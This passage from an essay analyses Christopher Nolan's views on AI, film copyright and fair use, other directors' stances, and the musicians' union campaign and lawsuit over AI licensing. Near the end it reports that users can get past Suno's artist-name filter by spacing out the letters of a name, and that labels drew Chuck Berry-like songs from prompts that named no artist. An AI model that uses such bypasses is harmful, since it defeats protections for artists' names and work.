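That claim is hard to accept about AI in general, and AFP noted in the same article that chatbots such as ChatGPT have attracted millions of users. Nolan's evidence, mainly his own children and online reactions to AI videos, supports the narrower claim that many young people dislike AI-generated video as entertainment.

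Even the narrower claim could be used against a studio in court, because an AI company's fair use defence depends partly on whether its product harms the market for films. Nolan, who is president of the directors' guild, told The Telegraph that young people were "utterly rejecting" AI. An AI company could quote him as evidence that nobody watches its videos instead of going to the cinema. The studio would have to reply that audiences are rejecting bad AI video and that the quality will improve, or that it lost a licence fee regardless of what audiences thought.

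### The Trojan horse made of glass

The "Trojan horse" remark comes from a 14 July 2026 interview with the French journalist Hugo Travers, who runs the YouTube channel HugoDécrypte. Travers brought up the comparison, according to Dunn's *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* (2026), and Nolan partly rejected it. He called AI "a transparent horse" made of glass, as quoted in Dawn's *Christopher Nolan says AI is a 'Trojan horse'* (2026), and said everyone knew the Greeks were inside.

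The Trojan horse worked because the Trojans didn't know what was in it. Nolan meant that the public, unlike the Trojans, is already suspicious of the people promoting AI and is right to question their motives. He also agreed with Travers that technology would always bring "great gifts", so Dunn overstates Nolan's position by writing in a heading that Nolan "completely rejects" AI in films.

Glass is a poor image for training data, though. It's obvious that AI companies want to sell something, but a studio usually can't tell whether its films were used to train the product.

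### Who answers for Frankenstein's monster?

In November Nolan returned to a theme from 2023, telling the *Hollywood Insiders* podcast that AI was "too big a catchall term" and that companies were using it to "absolve themselves of responsibility". *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations* quotes him as saying that they wanted to portray AI as a Frankenstein's monster that could get out of control and change the world without the companies having to account for it.

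He probably meant AI developers more than studios. In the same answer he complained that "these companies" hide behind fair use, the developers' defence. But he had included people in his own business in 2023, so he may not have meant to exempt the studios.

The word "AI" can refer to software that removes a wire from a shot, a chatbot, a missile guidance system or a video generator. If an executive says that AI is going to change cinema, it isn't clear which of these is meant or whom a director could ask to stop. Describing AI as a monster has a similar effect. In Mary Shelley's novel, though, the creature becomes dangerous after his maker, Victor Frankenstein, abandons him, and many readers blame Victor.

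If Nolan is right, people arguing about copyright should ask what people at a particular company did, rather than what "AI" has done to films. Someone decided to collect video, chose where to look, copied it, and decided whether to ask for a licence. Copyright law already deals with acts like these, so a judge can decide who copied a film such as *Oppenheimer* without deciding whether AI can run out of control. In the United States, a company that copies a film without permission, and has no defence such as fair use, is liable even if it didn't know it was infringing.

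Runway's leaked list of video channels and Meta's decision to train on a pirate library both fit this picture.

But the argument only shows who is responsible, not that they did anything unlawful. An AI company could admit to every copy it made and still win if the judge found the copying fair. Saying that companies "hide behind" fair use is also a little unfair, because a company that pleads it has to defend its copying in front of a judge. Nolan said there had already been "significant judgments" against the defence. The *Ross* ruling in September was one, but the two 2025 rulings on training language models favoured the AI companies.

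### What if nobody could have foreseen it?

AI developers can fairly object that they don't know everything a model will do. Nobody sets a video model's internal numbers by hand, so its engineers may be as surprised as anyone when it reproduces a shot from a particular film. Nolan accepted something like this in 2023, when he said scientists were asking what responsibility they have for technologies with "unintended consequences".

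But people choose the training data before training starts, however unpredictable the results, and the studios' training claims are about copying that data. Developers can also choose not to scrape the web, as Adobe says it did.

NVIDIA decided to collect video for its Cosmos model without checking every video for a copyright owner, though a developer might answer that nobody chose any particular film. The collection would take one person about 4,000 years to watch, which explains why nobody checked every video.

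Nolan's account of setting off the explosions for *Oppenheimer*, in a radio interview published by Michigan Public (2023), provides a useful comparison. He said the crew was always somewhat uncertain how the explosions would look and sound, and planned them with enormous care because safety came first. If an explosion had gone wrong, few people would have accepted its unpredictability as an excuse for not planning.

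The objection is more convincing when applied to outputs. If a user gets a video generator to make a scene that nobody at the company expected, the user has helped make it, and a claim that the company contributed to the infringement may depend on what the company intended. Nolan's argument is therefore stronger against unlicensed training than against recreations.

### A tool, a replacement or a training set

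Nolan's dislike of the catchall term makes sense because he has different views on three uses of AI that people often discuss together.

Nolan accepts AI as a tool under a director's control. He told AFP he expected it to produce useful "imaging tools", and No Film School's *Christopher Nolan on Leading the DGA Through Hollywood’s Identity Crisis* says he wants technology to be a "creative accelerator" rather than a shortcut for imagination.

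Nolan rejects AI as a replacement for people and called the idea that it could replace human creativity wholesale "a nonsense". The guild still has reason for a contract clause against replacement, because a studio can do harm without replacing everyone. It could cut an assistant director's job without believing that software can direct a film.

Nolan treats AI training as a question of permission and payment. Before the 2026 contract talks, he advocated licensing models that would pay creators when AI companies trained on their work, according to No Film School.

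A film production can raise any one of these issues without the others. If a director used a properly licensed program to extend a coastline, Nolan would have little to object to. If the studio used the same program to avoid hiring an illustrator, he could object to the lost job but not to the training. If the director used a program trained on pirated films, she would have full control of the tool, but its maker would have taken other directors' work to build it. Nolan doesn't say in the quoted interviews whether he thinks she should refuse to use it.

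Elon Musk gave a more extreme example in July, when he said his company's AI, Grok, would make a "historically accurate" film of the *Odyssey* by the end of the year, Dawn reported. Such a film would employ almost none of the people who normally work on a set, even if it infringed no copyright.

### George Lucas and the horse and buggy

George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, is the best-known film-maker to have welcomed AI in 2026. In *The Last Picture Show*, an interview with A Rabbit's Foot mainly about his new museum, he said AI makes films "much easier" to make. He compared the doubters to people who preferred the horse and buggy because cars break down, need petrol and might one day become tanks. "There's nothing you can do about it," he said. "That's progress, it's the future."

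Lucas and Nolan clearly differ in attitude, since Nolan wants people to resist the idea that nobody is in charge of where the technology goes. But Lucas doesn't mention training, and The A.V. Club noted that he gave few specifics about which AI tools he meant. Lucas sounds much like Nolan on accountability, saying that people are responsible for what they say and do, and that anyone who does something illegal should be punished.

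Lucas's comparison also leaves out copyright. Carmakers put buggy makers out of business without using their buggies to build cars, but developers need an enormous amount of existing footage to make a video generator. Someone could agree with Lucas about progress and still think developers should pay for that footage.

Lucas has also needed studios less than most directors have. After the success of *American Graffiti*, he renegotiated his *Star Wars* deal to keep the licensing and sequel rights, because he had more story to tell and "didn't want a studio sitting on it". Few guild members have ever had that much control over what happens to their films.

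### Martin Scorsese's storyboards

Martin Scorsese came out in favour of AI in June 2026 as an adviser to Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the image generator FLUX. He uses it for storyboards, the drawings that plan a film shot by shot. In Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*, he says he has drawn his own for 70 years and has always had trouble showing the crew what he sees in his head. Testing the software on a scene let him share his ideas with his production designer and cinematographer more quickly.

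The director controls this tool, and Nolan's general remarks give him no obvious reason to object to it. Scorsese's statement doesn't address training either, but the Art Directors Guild, the union for film designers and illustrators, raised the subject at once. It argued that software like this depends on copyrighted work "likely scraped from the internet without consent", according to TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support*.

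The word "likely" matters because the quoted parts of the statement give no specific evidence about how Black Forest Labs trained FLUX. But the union had good reason to raise the question, and a director who cares about artists' consent would want to know the answer before recommending the product.

The union also saw a threat to jobs in what Scorsese considered a convenience. He may be replacing only his own drawing, but a director who can't draw would normally need an illustrator. Scorsese also has a business connection to the company. His manager co-founded the investment firm that introduced him to it, TheWrap reported, citing The New York Times.

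### Spielberg and del Toro

Steven Spielberg's position is closer to Nolan's. He said on a podcast in 2026 that he was "withholding judgment" until he saw how people used AI. He would be happy for AI to help find locations, but not to join a writers' room or tell him where to put the camera. Guillermo del Toro is much stricter than Nolan and told NPR in 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. *Sir Christopher Nolan thinks young people reject 'AI slop'* quotes both men.

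These remarks are about using AI to make films, which is a separate issue from training AI on finished ones. A studio could keep AI off every Spielberg and del Toro set and still sell an AI company the right to train on all their films.

### James Cameron on input and output

James Cameron, the director of *Avatar* and *Titanic*, disagrees about training. On a podcast run by Meta in April 2025, he said that people who worry about training data and about who should be paid for it were "looking at it all wrong", as quoted by the film site JoBlo. He argued that every human artist is also a model, trained on a lifetime of experience, so the law should deal with "what's the output, not what's the input", according to TheWrap's *James Cameron Reveals What Makes Him Hopeful Yet ‘Queasy’ About AI*. In his view, nobody can tell a screenwriter what to watch, but if the script is too much like *Star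 Wars*, everybody will worry about a lawsuit and the writer won't get paid.

Cameron has a stake in the question because he sits on the board of Stability AI, as Popverse's *Avatar creator James Cameron is cautiously pro-generative AI* points out. Stability AI and Meta were both defending copyright lawsuits when he appeared on Meta's podcast. He is more cautious about AI in his own films. JoBlo's *James Cameron wonders if AI could be used to cut the budget* mentions a reported title card on *Avatar: Fire and Ash* saying the film was made without generative AI.

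His rule would help both studios and developers. A studio could compare a video with its film without spending a year trying to see the training data, and a developer would know that it could train freely as long as it kept lookalikes out of the results. But the rule would do almost nothing for directors whose films have no recognizable character like Darth Vader.

Cameron's comparison with human artists has other problems. He can watch a film without copying it, and he normally pays to see it. He also can't turn what he has learned into millions of videos a day, a difference in scale that Judge Chhabria stressed too.

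Cameron also says that a screenwriter has a "built in ethical filter" and avoids plagiarism by remembering where ideas came from ("I know my sources") and knowing how far to move away from them. Developers of video models generally discard information about where their clips came from when they prepare them. Even a law that judged only outputs would therefore work better if developers had to keep a record of the inputs.

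## How do the musicians' demands in Human Made, Human Paid compare?

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) asks for more than Nolan does. Nolan wants film studios to enforce their copyrights against AI companies. The major record labels have already done that for their recordings, and two of them then sold licences to companies they had sued. The AFM says the musicians on those recordings received nothing, so it wants musicians to be able to veto such licences and to get a share of the money.

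### Consent, credit and compensation

The AFM launched its Human Made, Human Paid campaign on 20 October 2026, two weeks before it was due to resume contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. The talks cover the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), which sets pay and conditions for instrumental musicians, arrangers and others who work on the labels' recordings. Many are session musicians, whom a label hires to play but doesn't bill as the artist. Local 802 AFM (2026), the union's New York branch, says these four companies own most recorded popular music.

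*AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) sets out the three demands. Consent means that musicians could approve or refuse the use of their recorded performances to train generative AI or to build synthetic copies of their singing or playing. Credit means full attribution whenever recordings by union members are used as training data. Compensation means a direct share of the revenue when a label licenses its catalogue to an AI company.

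Crediting musicians by name when their recordings are in a training set would help them get paid, because they can't claim payment for a recording if they don't know that the label licensed it.

The American Federation of Musicians doesn't oppose AI as such. Its campaign website, *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), says "We are not here to fight technology or tools for music creation." The union was still making all three demands in a bargaining update on 1 November, according to The Trichordist. Talks were due to resume two days later, and neither side appears to have announced an agreement since.

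### What the labels licensed

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two companies whose software generates songs from written descriptions. The labels had tested the software with prompts that named no artist. One prompt included "1950s rock and roll", "12 bar blues" and an "energetic male vocalist", and produced 29 outputs that the labels thought evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) recounts this test and quotes the labels' warning that AI-made music would "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists".

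Within a year and a half, two of the three labels had made deals. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Udio's planned licensed service, reportedly called Starstruck, is meant to let fans make covers, remixes and new tracks from particular artists' recordings. According to the union's complaint, the rights holders, not the fans, will reportedly own the results. Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA, NMPA and more file amicus brief backing music publishers against Anthropic* reports that all three majors have also licensed music to another AI company, KLAY Vision.

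The labels have accepted a form of consent, since Starstruck is to use only artists and recordings that have opted in. But reports of the opt-in mention artists and songwriters, not session musicians, so a guitarist who played on a singer's record may have no say if she opts in.

Sony has settled with neither company. After examining Udio's training data, it asked to add 30,442 recordings to its lawsuit against the company. The judge refused because the evidence-gathering was nearly over, and kept the case at 333 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. The film studios only recently won access to Midjourney's training data, and they could likewise find their films there too late to add them all to their case.

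No film studio has announced a deal like Universal Music's or Warner Music's, but the labels' example suggests what could happen if studios grant Nolan's request. The studios could sue, the AI companies could offer to pay, and the people who made the films could then have to argue with the studios about the money.

### Is AI training a "new use"?

The AFM sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York on 5 June 2026. It says they broke Article 21 of the SRLA, which applies when a label uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The label must then pay the musicians what they would have earned under whichever AFM agreement covers the new purpose, at that agreement's current rates.

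Suppose a label licenses a 1975 recording by ten musicians for a film, and the union's current film agreement would pay each of them a hypothetical $400 for the session. The label owes the musicians $4,000, plus pension contributions. For some uses, such as video games, the article instead gives musicians a percentage of the label's licensing revenue.

The label also has to tell the union which recordings it has licensed, who played on them, what the licensee will do with them and when the licence was granted. The union argues that AI training is a new use because the SRLA doesn't cover it. It also argues that the labels have neither paid nor supplied this information.

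Universal replies that the article's main clause only applies rates set in other AFM agreements and doesn't promise a royalty on every new use. No AFM agreement covers AI, so Universal says it owes nothing, as Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* explains. Warner accuses the union of suing to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales".

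On payment, Universal's reading fits the wording well, because the formula can't produce a figure without a second agreement. The video game provision also supports this reading, since it suggests that the two sides wrote in a percentage when they wanted one. The union can answer that a clause about purposes the contract doesn't cover exists for uses that nobody foresaw. The union's new-use provisions date to the 1940s, long before streaming.

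The union has a better case on notice than on money. A label can name the recordings it licensed without knowing what rate applies, so the judge could reject the claim for money and still let the notice claim continue. That would help the union a good deal in the contract talks, because it doesn't know what the labels sold. In its complaint, the union makes most of its allegations about the licences "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

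On 5 August, Universal asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss the case, and Warner Records and Atlantic, a Warner label, did the same on 14 August. The union filed its opposition in September, and there are no reports of a ruling. The two sides don't have to exchange evidence in the meantime, according to ESCA Legal's *Marked* (2026). If Ramos lets the case go ahead, the labels may have to disclose the licences. If he dismisses it, the musicians will have to win their AI protections in the contract talks, according to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026). Universal has said it would rather settle the matter through negotiation, according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026).

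The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy because they spoke up for human creators when they sued the AI companies, then kept the proceeds. This argument is effective in public but weaker in court. A label can consistently say that AI companies owe it a fee because it owns the recordings, and that it owes the musicians only what their contract provides.

### Has Nolan endorsed the campaign?

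Neither Nolan nor the DGA appears to have endorsed Human Made, Human Paid. Nolan's quoted remarks from November don't mention it, and the campaign's website mentions neither him nor the guild. The comparison comes from the blog The Trichordist, which wrote on 10 November that his position "strongly resonates" with the musicians' campaign. In October, before Nolan gave his interview, the blog's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) asked whether the owners of recordings can bargain away interests that belong to the performers.

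The comparison is still a useful one, because both unions represent people who depend on copyrights that other companies own.

| | Nolan and the DGA | The musicians' union |
|---|---|---|
| Usual copyright owner | The studio | The record label |
| Main request to the owner | Enforce the copyrights against AI companies | Get musicians' approval before licensing, and share the revenue |
| Veto over training | Not in Nolan's quoted remarks | Yes |
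| Credit for training | Not in Nolan's quoted remarks | Yes |
| Payment | Nolan wants licence money to reach members, but has named no share | A direct share of licensing revenue |
| Current contract | Notice of some licences and a meeting about pay | Notice and payment for new uses, though the labels deny that they owe payment for AI |

The musicians' demands depend on the enforcement that Nolan wants. If courts decide that training on unlicensed recordings is fair use, AI companies won't need a licence, so the musicians will have nothing to veto and no fee to share. The musicians therefore need the labels to keep winning, or at least settling, cases against AI companies, even while their union is suing two of the labels.

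A veto would also be hard to administer. The campaign's published demands don't specify what happens if the musicians on a recording disagree. If 40 string players worked on a track and each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a licence, the chance that all 40 would agree is about 13% (0.95⁴⁰). The union could avoid this by letting a majority decide or by consenting on everyone's behalf, but then a player's work could be used for training over her objection. A feature film, with hundreds of people in its credits, would have the same problem unless only a few of them had a vote.

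The guild might not want every director to have a veto. In February, Nolan spoke of getting the full value from copyrights, and an AI company would pay less for a library if any director could withdraw a film from it. A guaranteed share of the fee would be more useful than a veto to directors who care more about their residuals than about keeping their films out of training data.

### Does a label own the performer's voice?

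The Trichordist argues that owning a recording doesn't give a label ownership of the names and identities of the musicians who play on it, such as the guitarists Jay Graydon and Skunk Baxter. Publicity rights are the state-law rights in a person's name, voice and likeness. Johnny Cash's estate, for instance, sued Coca-Cola in 2025 under Tennessee's publicity law rather than copyright law, according to Music Copyright Infringement Resource's *InPlay*.

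Musicians need these state laws more than directors do because copyright protects sound recordings from imitation less than it protects films. Under section 114 of the federal statute, the copyright in a sound recording doesn't stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates it. An AI company will argue that its songs are such imitations. Films have no such exception, so a studio can sue over a video that comes too close to its film even if the maker created every frame from scratch.

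The best-known case on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Bette Midler had turned down a car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit held that an advertiser may not deliberately imitate the distinctive voice of a widely known singer to sell a product.

But the same court later ruled against a singer, which weakens the blog's argument. Debra Laws recorded "Very Special" in 1981, and the label that owned the recording licensed a sample of it for a duet by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Laws sued over the use of her voice. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the judges held that federal copyright law overrode her state claims because she was really objecting to the use of a copyrighted recording. A label could similarly argue that a training licence covers the voice on the recordings it owns. The singer would have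 a stronger claim if the trained model then generated new singing in her voice.

Publicity rights would do little for most of the union's members. *Midler* protects only well-known voices, and although Graydon and Baxter are famous among guitarists, few listeners could recognise a viola player in a string section. A session musician's best protection is the union contract, as it is for an assistant director.

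### "Make it look like a Christopher Nolan movie"

Suppose a user types The Trichordist's example prompt into a video generator and gets a three-minute heist scene, told out of order, with enormous sets and a ticking clock on the soundtrack.

Copyright probably wouldn't help, because it doesn't protect a style or a way of telling a story. Warner Bros. could object if the scene closely copied a sequence from *Inception*, but not if it merely felt like one.

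California law forbids knowingly using someone's name without permission on products, or to advertise or sell them. Here the user typed Nolan's name, so the AI company might say that it hadn't used the name itself. Nolan could reply that the company charges for a product that recognises his name and responds to it.

A court is already considering a similar argument about music. In August 2026 the songwriter Jason Isbell brought a class action against Suno, alleging that it had built musicians' identities into its model so that users could prompt for them by name. On 3 November Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Klein (2026) in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. Suno compares such a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and says that the First Amendment protects using a name to describe a style. It also argues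 that states can't protect artistic styles that Congress chose to leave unprotected.

Suno says its software replaces artists' names with descriptions before the prompt reaches the model, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Isbell counters in the complaint that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name. If a video company replaced "Christopher Nolan" with "non-linear story, practical effects", Nolan would have a weaker claim than if the model had learned to respond to his name.

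Nolan might also argue that the style alone identifies him. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a board of letters. The advertisement didn't use her name or face, but viewers knew who was meant. Nolan would have to show that viewers recognise him, and not just his films, in the heist scene. That is harder because much of what viewers think of as his look may be the work of his cinematographers, Wally Pfister, who shot all his features from *Memento* to *The Dark Knight Rises*, and Hoyte van Hoytema, who has shot them since *Interstellar*. The scrambled chronology is more clearly his own, but any film-maker is free to tell a story out of order.

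The prompt alone therefore probably doesn't violate Nolan's rights under current US law, though a ruling for Isbell would make that less certain. Nolan would have a much better case if the company advertised its software by promising Christopher Nolan films, because it would then be using his name to sell something. Klein reports that Suno withdrew an advertisement featuring Mary J. Blige after learning that she hadn't authorised it.

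Directors wouldn't have to wait for the courts if their guild could persuade studios to require, in their training licences, a limit on prompts that name directors. AI companies can build such a limit into their software, as OpenAI did when it designed DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator, to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. But a user could still describe the style without the name, as the labels did when they used "12 bar blues" and "energetic male vocalist" to get something like Chuck Berry.
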